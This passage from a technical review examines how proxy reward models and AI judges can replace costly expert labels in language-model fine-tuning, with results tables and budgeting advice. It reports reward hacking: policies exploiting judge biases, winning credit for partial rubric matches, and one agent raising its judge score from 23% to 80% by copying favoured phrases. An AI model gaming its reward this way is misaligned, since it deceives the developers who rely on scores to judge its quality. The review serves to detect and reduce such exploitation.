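In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the expert, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gain closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, and formulas in which it grew with $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. But Aouad and colleagues collected 300 comparisons for every prompt and raised $M$ by adding prompts, so 1,500 comparisons would have covered five prompts. Most developers would spread their labels over far more prompts. The study also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one. I trust the general shape of the result more than any specific drift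 limit calculated from it.

Training with DPO on the proxy's labels can also lead to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the reference. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, DPO and best-of-n.

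### AI judges and rubrics

AI judges are open to the same exploitation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an AI judge's score as a sum:

$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a liking for long or flattering answers, and $\epsilon$ is noise. In these terms, over-optimisation raises $B$ but not $r_{\text{true}}$. An audit before training measures $B$ only for the answers the policy writes at that point.

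Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how much can change afterwards. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with rubrics, using either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stood in for the expert as reference models. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many all three reference models rejected.

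| | GPT-4o mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
| New credits rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain | 0.316 and still rising at the end |

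By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new medical credits the judge gave were wrong by the reference models' standard, even though its 83% agreement might pass an audit. The pattern was the same with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The judge typically erred by crediting answers that met only part of a criterion or discussed the right topic without making the required point.

A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Even after the policy trained with the stronger judge, reference models preferred it to the original policy only when they saw the rubric. Those that judged without the rubric preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Experts who audit a policy trained on rubrics should therefore compare whole answers without seeing the rubric.

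Policies can still exploit reasoning judges, though less easily than non-reasoning ones. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned judges with 1.7 billion parameters and used gpt-oss-120b as the expert. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges scored very well with those judges and very badly with gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained with reasoning judges reached a higher peak score with gpt-oss-120b, and their scores then fell by less. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, within one model family, policies tend to exploit weaker judges faster. It also describes policies that did well with a gold judge partly by writing adversarial answers, so even a strong AI judge isn't a completely safe reference.

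### Signs during training

The proxy's own score gives almost no warning that training is exploiting it. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the score peaked at or near the end of training, even in the runs where quality had stopped improving much earlier. The signs below are more informative.

| Sign | First response |
|---|---|
| Proxy score rises while the audited win rate is flat | Stop and return to the best earlier version |
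| Answers get longer or drift quickly | Strengthen the drift penalty and audit long answers |
| Ensemble members disagree more | Use a pessimistic score |
| The starting model strongly disagrees with the proxy | Buy expert labels on those pairs |

The audited win rate is the most direct evidence for deciding when to stop training, but it needs new expert labels each time because the old ones cover answers the policy no longer writes. Suppose the policy's win rate against the starting model falls from 60% to 55% between two saved versions. Detecting this by comparing each version with the starting model would require an expert to judge about 750 pairs per version. Comparing the two versions directly would take about 380 pairs in total, since the newer one would win about 45% of the time. Four such checks by a physician would cost $15,200, about as much as the 1,500 labels used to build the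 proxy. The correction from audit labels described earlier can reduce the number of pairs needed, but it helps less as the policy exploits the proxy more and the proxy's verdicts match the expert's less closely.

A plan that needs fewer expert queries is to monitor training with a strong AI judge from a different model family, and to call the expert only when its scores and the training judge's diverge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does the monitoring part, grading the same answers with the training judge and a stronger one every 20 training steps. A constant bias in either judge shifts all of its scores by the same amount, so it can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. A bias that the two judges share could still hide a decline in answer quality.

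For training with rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. Within each run, the gap's movements correlated with the reference models' scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of when the scores reached theirs. These results are encouraging, but they come from four runs with one policy.

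Choosing when to stop training also uses expert queries, which are easy to overlook. Asghari and colleagues saved a version of their offline policy every 160 batches and tested each on 1,000 prompts with the simulated expert. For the run with 200,000 choices, this added about 20,000 judgements, roughly as many as their best online arm needed for training. The winning version's measured win rate will also be too high. If ten versions are equally good and the expert judges a different set of 380 pairs for each, the luckiest will look about 4 percentage points better than it is, so the final win rate should come from a fresh audit set.

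**Strengthening the drift penalty** limits how far the policy can go wrong, but it may not raise the gold score the policy reaches for a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended on how far the policy had drifted, whatever the size of the penalty, so the penalty in effect only made training stop earlier. They warn that this result could depend on their settings. In the 2024 study of DPO, a length penalty didn't relieve over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

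Asghari and colleagues had a related problem when their online policies suddenly collapsed during training. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version avoided it, but both gave worse final results than adding a small positive constant to every reward signal. That fix did not change the reward model, so the collapse may have come from the training algorithm rather than errors in the proxy. A developer who sees a sudden fall should check whether the algorithm is the cause before buying more labels.

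With an ensemble of reward models, the developer can use a **pessimistic score**, which is the members' average score minus a multiple of their disagreement. Suppose answer A averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and answer B averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 1.8 for A and 1.5 for B, so the policy no longer gains by moving towards B, which only some members score highly.

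Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a policy trained on an ordinary reward estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided that the labels cover good answers well enough. They also cite experiments from 2023 in which ensembles reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of reward models. One likely reason is that ensemble members share errors. In Melikidze and colleagues' ensemble, for example, all the members share one frozen model. If its features make every member overrate confident answers, the members agree, and the pessimistic score applies no penalty.

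**Collecting new expert labels.** Of these remedies, only new labels on the policy's current answers can correct the proxy. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a training run into $k$ rounds, with a newly trained proxy for each, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gain. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last. Asghari and colleagues provide better evidence that new labels help. They needed far fewer labels when they collected fresh choices during training, though their expert was simulated.

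Strong disagreement between the starting model and the proxy can help the developer choose which pairs to send to the expert. If the proxy gives its highest score to an answer that has a very low probability under the starting model, either the proxy has learned something new from the expert or it is wrong about unfamiliar text. The developer can compare the two rankings of several answers to each prompt and send the expert the cases where they differ most. Disagreement alone is not a reason to stop training, because a proxy that always agreed with the starting model could not improve it.

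New labels help only if the proxy can learn from them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a self-improving agent raised its AI judge score from 23% to 80% by copying phrases that the judge favoured. The researchers also spent six rounds rewriting the prompt for a code-quality judge, using 54 expert-labelled code repositories. The judge overfitted to the ten cases they had tuned it on and came no closer to human judgement in general. A prompt may be the wrong place to put expert labels when training rewards the policy for exploiting loopholes in it.

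Some remedies are specific to rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the policy can't keep training on one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins, and describes the two approaches as complementary.

### What simulated experts leave untested

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which a model played the expert.

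| Study | Whose judgement was the reference |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A 6-billion-parameter reward model |
| Razin and colleagues | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| Aouad and colleagues | A 70-billion-parameter reward model |
| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Qwen 3 235B |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 |
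| *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* | gpt-oss-120b |
| Malik and colleagues | Programs, AI judges and manual checks |
| *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* | Expert labels on 54 code repositories |

A simulated expert may share the proxy's errors, since both are usually language models trained on similar text. Suppose both overrate confident medical advice. As the policy becomes more confident, the simulated expert's score keeps rising, so the experiment shows no over-optimisation even though a physician would have seen the advice get worse. Gao and colleagues cite the similarity between reward models as one reason their results might not apply to people. Mahmoud and colleagues did check their reference models against human graders, and found that the models agreed with the graders about as much as the graders agreed with each other.

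Simulated experts are also more consistent than people. Gao and colleagues' simulated expert always gave the same verdict on the same pair. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with random errors that changed a third of the labels, and their formula still fitted nearly as well. But those errors were independent, so they average out over many labels, and a physician's errors may not. If fatigue raises a physician's error rate from 10% to 25% over a long session, the last labels carry only about 40% as much information as the first. If a tired physician also tends to choose the longer answer, the proxy will learn that preference too.

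These experiments also don't test whether experts' choices match what they want. An expert in a hurry may choose an answer that only looks correct. A proxy trained on that choice will reproduce the mistake, and the same expert will approve it if they audit the proxy in the same hurry.

A developer can check for some of this by repeating 30 of the 300 audit pairs late in the session, with the two answers swapped. These 30 extra comparisons give a rough measure of how consistent the expert is. For the final comparison between policies, the expert should have more time and be able to look up facts, and a second expert should also judge the pairs where a mistake would do the most harm.

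## Combining a proxy with other ways of saving expert queries

Chen and colleagues expected their proxy to combine well with methods that save queries while keeping the judge fixed, but they didn't test this. Whether the savings combine depends on which queries each method removes.

### When savings multiply

A second method saves expert queries only if it reduces the number of expert labels the proxy needs. Some of the methods Chen and colleagues had in mind, such as better training losses, instead reduce the number of preference pairs the policy needs, but the proxy still needs as many expert labels as before. If a better loss lets the policy learn from 10,000 pairs instead of 20,000, it saves $100,000 when a physician labels every pair at $10, but only $100 when a proxy labels them at one cent each.

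For methods that do reduce the proxy's own labels, the total number of expert queries is

$$m = A + \frac{N}{s_1\, s_{2\mid 1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training labels needed without a proxy, $s_1$ is the factor by which the proxy reduces it, and $s_{2\mid 1}$ is the further reduction from the second method once the proxy is in place. $A$ is the number of validation and audit labels. The savings on training labels multiply if the second method works as well with the proxy as it does alone.

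The savings from a proxy and from active selection may overlap. Suppose a proxy cuts the labels needed from 200,000 to 20,000, and active selection has halved the number of labels in tests on a fixed dataset. If the two remove different queries, 10,000 labels remain. But much of selection's benefit in those tests may have come from skipping old answers unlike anything the policy now writes, and a proxy trained only on the policy's current answers already has that benefit. If skipping those answers reduced the labels by a factor of 1.6, and choosing well among the rest reduced them by the other 1.25, selection adds only the factor of 1.25 and 16,000 labels remain.

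Neither method reduces the number of audit labels needed. At the sample sizes suggested earlier, validation takes 200 labels, the first audit takes 300, and the four checks during training take about 1,500 in total, which brings the sum to about 2,000. The table adds these to the training labels for this project and for one where the proxy needs only 1,000 training labels.

| Plan | Large project, training | Large project, total | Small project, training | Small project, total |
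|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 20,000 | 22,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| With selection, no overlap | 10,000 | 12,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| With selection, overlapping | 16,000 | 18,000 | 800 | 2,800 |

In the small project, halving the training labels cuts the total by only 17%, so an audit that needs fewer expert queries could help more than a better selection rule.

Before paying any physicians, a developer can use a strong model as the expert to measure how much the two methods' savings overlap. This takes four sets of training runs: one with neither method, one with each alone, and one with both. Comparing how many labels each set needs to reach the same win rate shows whether the savings multiply.

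### Updating the proxy while the policy trains

The most promising combination is to keep collecting expert labels on the policy's latest answers and use them to update the proxy during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a version of its method that does this by periodically retraining the reward model on new labels. The method also rescales the reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because if retraining doubled the scores, it would in effect halve the penalty for drifting from the original model.

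The strongest evidence for this approach comes from Asghari and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team. In the best version of their method, each cycle works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. The reward model, which has an ensemble of 100 small heads to measure uncertainty, predicts the expert's choice for all 120 possible pairs of answers to each prompt. The expert judges the pair on which the heads' predictions vary most.
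3. The 64 choices update the reward model and its heads.
4. The policy trains on the pair that the expert judged and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores.
5. The policy writes 16 answers to each of another 64 prompts, which the expert never sees. It trains on two pairs per prompt, matching the highest score with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest.

Each cycle therefore trains the policy on 256 pairs, of which the expert has judged 64. Even on those 64, the policy doesn't use the expert's choice directly. The strength of the push towards an answer is

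$$p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$$

where $p$ is the updated reward model's probability that the expert would prefer that answer, and $\epsilon$ is the small constant that keeps training from collapsing. If $p$ is 0.8 for one answer, it is 0.2 for the other, so the pushes are 0.3 and −0.3 before adding the constant. Everything the policy learns from the expert passes through the proxy.

In one example of the selection rule, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral", while the pair with the least was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which would teach the reward model almost nothing.

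They compared four versions of the training process:

| Version | Policy that writes the answers for the expert | Pair the expert judges | Pairs that train the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy throughout | Random | Random |
| Periodic | New policy every 25,600 choices | Random | Random |
| Online | Updated after every 64 choices | Random, from 16 answers | Judged pair, plus pairs with high and low scores |
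| Information-directed | Updated after every 64 choices | Most uncertain, from 16 answers | Judged pair, plus pairs with high and low scores |

The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline version's results with 200,000. According to the newsletter *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the periodic and online versions improved on the offline one by less.

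The periodic version best isolates the effect of fresh queries, because it otherwise trains the same way as the offline version. But the two are identical for the first 25,600 choices, which is more than the best version needed in total. So the experiment doesn't show what a developer with 1,000 labels would gain from refreshing the proxy every 250 labels.

Several differences could explain the gap between the offline and online versions. The online version uses fresher answers, but it also updates its models continuously, trains on pairs with wide gaps in score, and includes the constant $\epsilon$. The gap between the online and information-directed versions is easier to interpret because the main change is how pairs are chosen. The best version also used a more complex scoring head, but the same kind of head did not improve the other versions.

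Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the expert's choices on fresh queries, without a reward model. Their best attempt did somewhat better than the offline version but much worse than the online version, which also used a reward model. This is the closest thing to a test of whether a proxy and fresh queries work well together, and it suggests that they do.

Selecting queries also seems to help a proxy more than a policy trained directly on the labels. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, chose queries by uncertainty while training a reward model and reached high performance with far fewer queries. The policy stayed fixed, so its improvement can't explain the saving. Oh and colleagues, who saw little benefit from selection, trained their policies without a proxy. They think random pairs do nearly as well because a modern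 model's own answers are already varied enough and the model has already learned much of what it needs.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues project that with a million choices, their method would match offline training on a billion, a gain of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each version's win rate over the starting policy with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

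where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are constants. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for the best version as for the offline one. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the gain at a million choices would be about 230. The billion offline choices are also 5,000 times as many as the researchers had prompts for. And the curve assumes that the win rate can approach 100%, though a 9-billion-parameter model probably reaches its limit before then.

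Even the tenfold gain may be smaller in practice. The researchers developed each version by trial and error, which cost little with a simulated rater but would be expensive with physicians. They also say they don't give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

A human expert would slow the training down too. At four minutes per comparison, one physician would need more than four hours to judge each batch of 64, while the computers sat idle. Eight physicians would take about half an hour. A developer with only one physician could use larger batches, such as 250 comparisons every few days, but the answers would be slightly out of date.

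### Refreshing the proxy without new labels

One can also adapt the proxy to the policy's new answers without querying the expert. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, train a reward model and a policy in the usual way, retrain the reward model using the policy's answers, and then retrain the policy from the start.

The more successful variant creates preference pairs from agreement among the policy's own answers. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt, and a program groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains a big enough share of the answers, its highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and a random answer from another group becomes the rejected one. For example, if seven of ten answers to a question about headaches recommend an examination and three attribute the headaches to stress, the preferred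 answer is one that recommends an examination and the rejected answer is one that attributes them to stress.

With 10,000 preference pairs labelled by people, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 55.1% to 57.4%, as judged by people. The test had only 805 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, and chance could explain the gain. The win rate also rose by 3 to 5 points on all three benchmarks where AI judges compared the answers. But the method assumes that the most common answer is the best one, so if seven of the ten answers had blamed stress, the proxy would have learned to prefer that mistake.

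Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take a different approach and reweight the expert's old labels. Their argument is that a reward model is usually too simple to match the expert everywhere, so the version that best fits the starting policy's answers is not the best fit for later ones. Even unlimited labels on the old answers wouldn't solve this. They therefore give each old pair the weight

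$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy that wrote the answers. If the current policy is four times as likely to write one of the answers and half as likely to write the other, the pair counts double. The developer has to know how probable each answer was under the policy that wrote it, which rules out most public preference datasets.

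These weights vary so widely that a few pairs could dominate training. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raise each weight to the power of 0.001 and flatten the weights further with a second adjustment. After the first step alone, a pair that has become a million times more probable counts only 1.4% more than before. This leaves so little reweighting that the method's success probably has other causes as well.

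The table gives win rates against the reference answers in two datasets, with a public 8-billion-parameter reward model as the expert. The results for Lang and colleagues' method come from Ackermann and colleagues' own version of it.

| Policy and task | PPO | Lang and colleagues' method | Reweighting, two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
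| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

Reweighting did best in every row, but Ackermann and colleagues also changed the drift penalty to measure distance from the latest policy after each retraining, rather than from the original one. In a separate set of single runs, standard PPO scored 59.6%, and changing only the drift penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further, and the reweighted proxy added between one and four points. Just weakening the original penalty did not match the full method.

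Neither study compared its method with collecting new expert labels, so we don't know how many queries either could save. The savings probably overlap with those from fresh queries, since both address the mismatch between the answers the proxy was trained on and those the policy now gives. These methods make most sense between rounds of labelling, or once the labelling budget has run out.

### Exploring with the policy

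Fresh queries can still waste labels if the policy keeps writing similar answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that standard online training explores only through the randomness of the policy's sampling. Suppose the policy recommends an examination in 1% of its answers. If the expert sees two random answers to each prompt, the expert can prefer that advice in only about one query in 50. Raising the share to 5% would make it about one in ten.

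One way to encourage such exploration is VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation), which the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers. In each round, the expert compares two answers from the current policy, and the developer fits a new reward model by minimising

$$\ell(r,\mathcal D) - \alpha\, J^{\star}(r)$$

Here $\ell$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on all the labels so far, $J^{\star}(r)$ is the highest value any policy could reach if the scores $r$ were correct, and $\alpha$ is the weight on this second term. Among reward models that fit the labels about equally well, the rule favours one under which some policy would achieve a very high value. The policy then tries the answers that this optimistic model rates highly, and the expert's next labels either confirm the high scores or lower them.

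Optimism is safe only because the expert corrects scores that are too high. If a fixed proxy replaced the expert, those scores would go uncorrected, and the policy would seek out the answers that the proxy overrates. Exploration would then save proxy judgements that cost a cent each while making over-optimisation more likely. With a proxy that is updated, a sensible compromise would be to use optimistic scores to find answers for the expert to judge and pessimistic scores to train the policy that users will get.

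Choosing pairs from a larger set of answers also provides some exploration. When the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt instead of two, the chance that at least one recommends an examination rises from 2% to 15%. An uncertainty rule can then pick that answer for the expert to judge, with no change to how the policy trains. But this works only for answers that the policy already writes occasionally.

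### Tasks with checkable answers

In maths and some other subjects, a program can score an answer once it has the correct result. Finding that result is the expensive part, so in an expert query here, the expert solves a problem rather than scoring answers or choosing between them. A cheap proxy is to have the policy solve each problem several times and treat its most common result as correct.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on this majority answer alone improves the policy at first and then makes it collapse. Training on a wrong majority answer makes the same mistake more common, which produces more wrong majorities. When the researchers hid the wrong majority answers from the policy, training stayed stable.

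They also show that some corrections are worth much more than others. Suppose the policy solves a problem eight times and gets 12 five times and 15 three times. The majority answer rewards the five attempts that gave 12. Each attempt's push on the policy is its reward minus the average for the group, divided by the standard deviation. The value of a correction is the distance between the pushes under the majority answer and those under the true one:

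| True answer | Push on the attempts giving 12 | Push on the attempts giving 15 | Distance from the majority's pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0 |
| 15 | −0.77 | 1.29 | 5.66 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 |

Expert queries are best used on problems that the policy sometimes solves but usually gets wrong, because the true answer reverses the direction of the training update for every attempt. If no attempt is right, the true answer only removes the harmful training signal.

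The developer can't calculate this distance without the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict it. Their method, CARE, uses information such as the distribution of results, the length of the solutions, and the policy's internal state. The first classifier finds the problems where the majority is most likely to be right. CARE keeps the majority answer for these, giving less weight to the less certain ones. The second classifier ranks the remaining problems by the predicted value of a correction, and CARE requests true answers for those at the top and drops the rest. In the best setting for the 4-billion-parameter model, it kept the majority answer for 25% of problems, requested the true answer for 20%, and dropped the other 55%.

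The table shows average scores on six maths tests. In the third row, the researchers used the true answers to find the most valuable corrections, then kept the majority answers for all other problems.

| Labels used for training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers for the most valuable 20% | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
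| CARE, with true answers for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

With a fifth of the labels, CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between majority answers and full labelling. On the smallest model, it matched full labelling with 40% of the labels.

Dropping unreliable labels appears to matter as much as choosing what to ask. CARE had to predict which corrections would be valuable, yet it did better than the arm that was given this information, because that arm kept the incorrect majority answers. When Wang and colleagues trained the simpler selection methods only on the expert answers they had requested, all of those methods improved. CARE still beat most of them, but by less than the table shows.

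CARE combines a proxy with fresh attempts by the policy, active selection and dropping. Its tests covered only maths and logic puzzles, where two attempts agree exactly or not at all. Attempts at medical advice rarely produce a clear majority answer, so in medicine CARE would suit questions with one short answer, such as a dose or a diagnosis code.

### Which combinations to try first

| Combination | Status | Evidence or reason |
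|---|---|---|
| Updated proxy and fresh queries | Tested together | Large saving for Asghari and colleagues, with a simulated expert |
| The same, with uncertain pairs sent to the expert | Tested together | Best of their four versions |
| Fixed proxy and k-centre selection | Tested together | No clear saving for Chen and colleagues |
| Majority answers, selected true answers and dropping | Tested together | Worked for Wang and colleagues on maths and logic |
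| Selection and fresh queries, without a proxy | Overlapping | Little or no gain for Oh and colleagues |
| Reweighted old labels and fresh queries | Probably overlapping | Both correct the same mismatch |
| Policy-side exploration and uncertain pairs | Probably overlapping | Both look for answers whose quality is in doubt |
| Policy-side exploration and a fixed proxy | Plausible but untested | Saves few expert labels and risks over-optimisation |
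| Updated proxy and a bias-corrected training loss | Plausible but untested | The correction needs labels that the proxy hasn't trained on |

For a developer with one or two thousand comparisons from physicians, a reasonable order is:

1. Set aside the validation and audit labels first, since no other method can replace them.
2. Start from the best public reward model or AI judge available, so that the expert's labels only have to correct it.
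3. Buy the training labels in three or four rounds, each on the current policy's answers, and choose the pairs at random to begin with.
4. Have the proxy label extra pairs, including some on prompts that the expert never sees. This costs only computing time.
5. If an audit shows that the policy has improved, measure the drift penalty from that version in the next round. Without the audit, this could simply let the policy drift further in a bad direction.
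6. After a few hundred labels, send the expert the pairs on which the proxy is most uncertain. Keep some random pairs as well, to catch confident mistakes.
7. Add policy-side exploration only if the policy's answers have become so similar that the expert has little to choose between.
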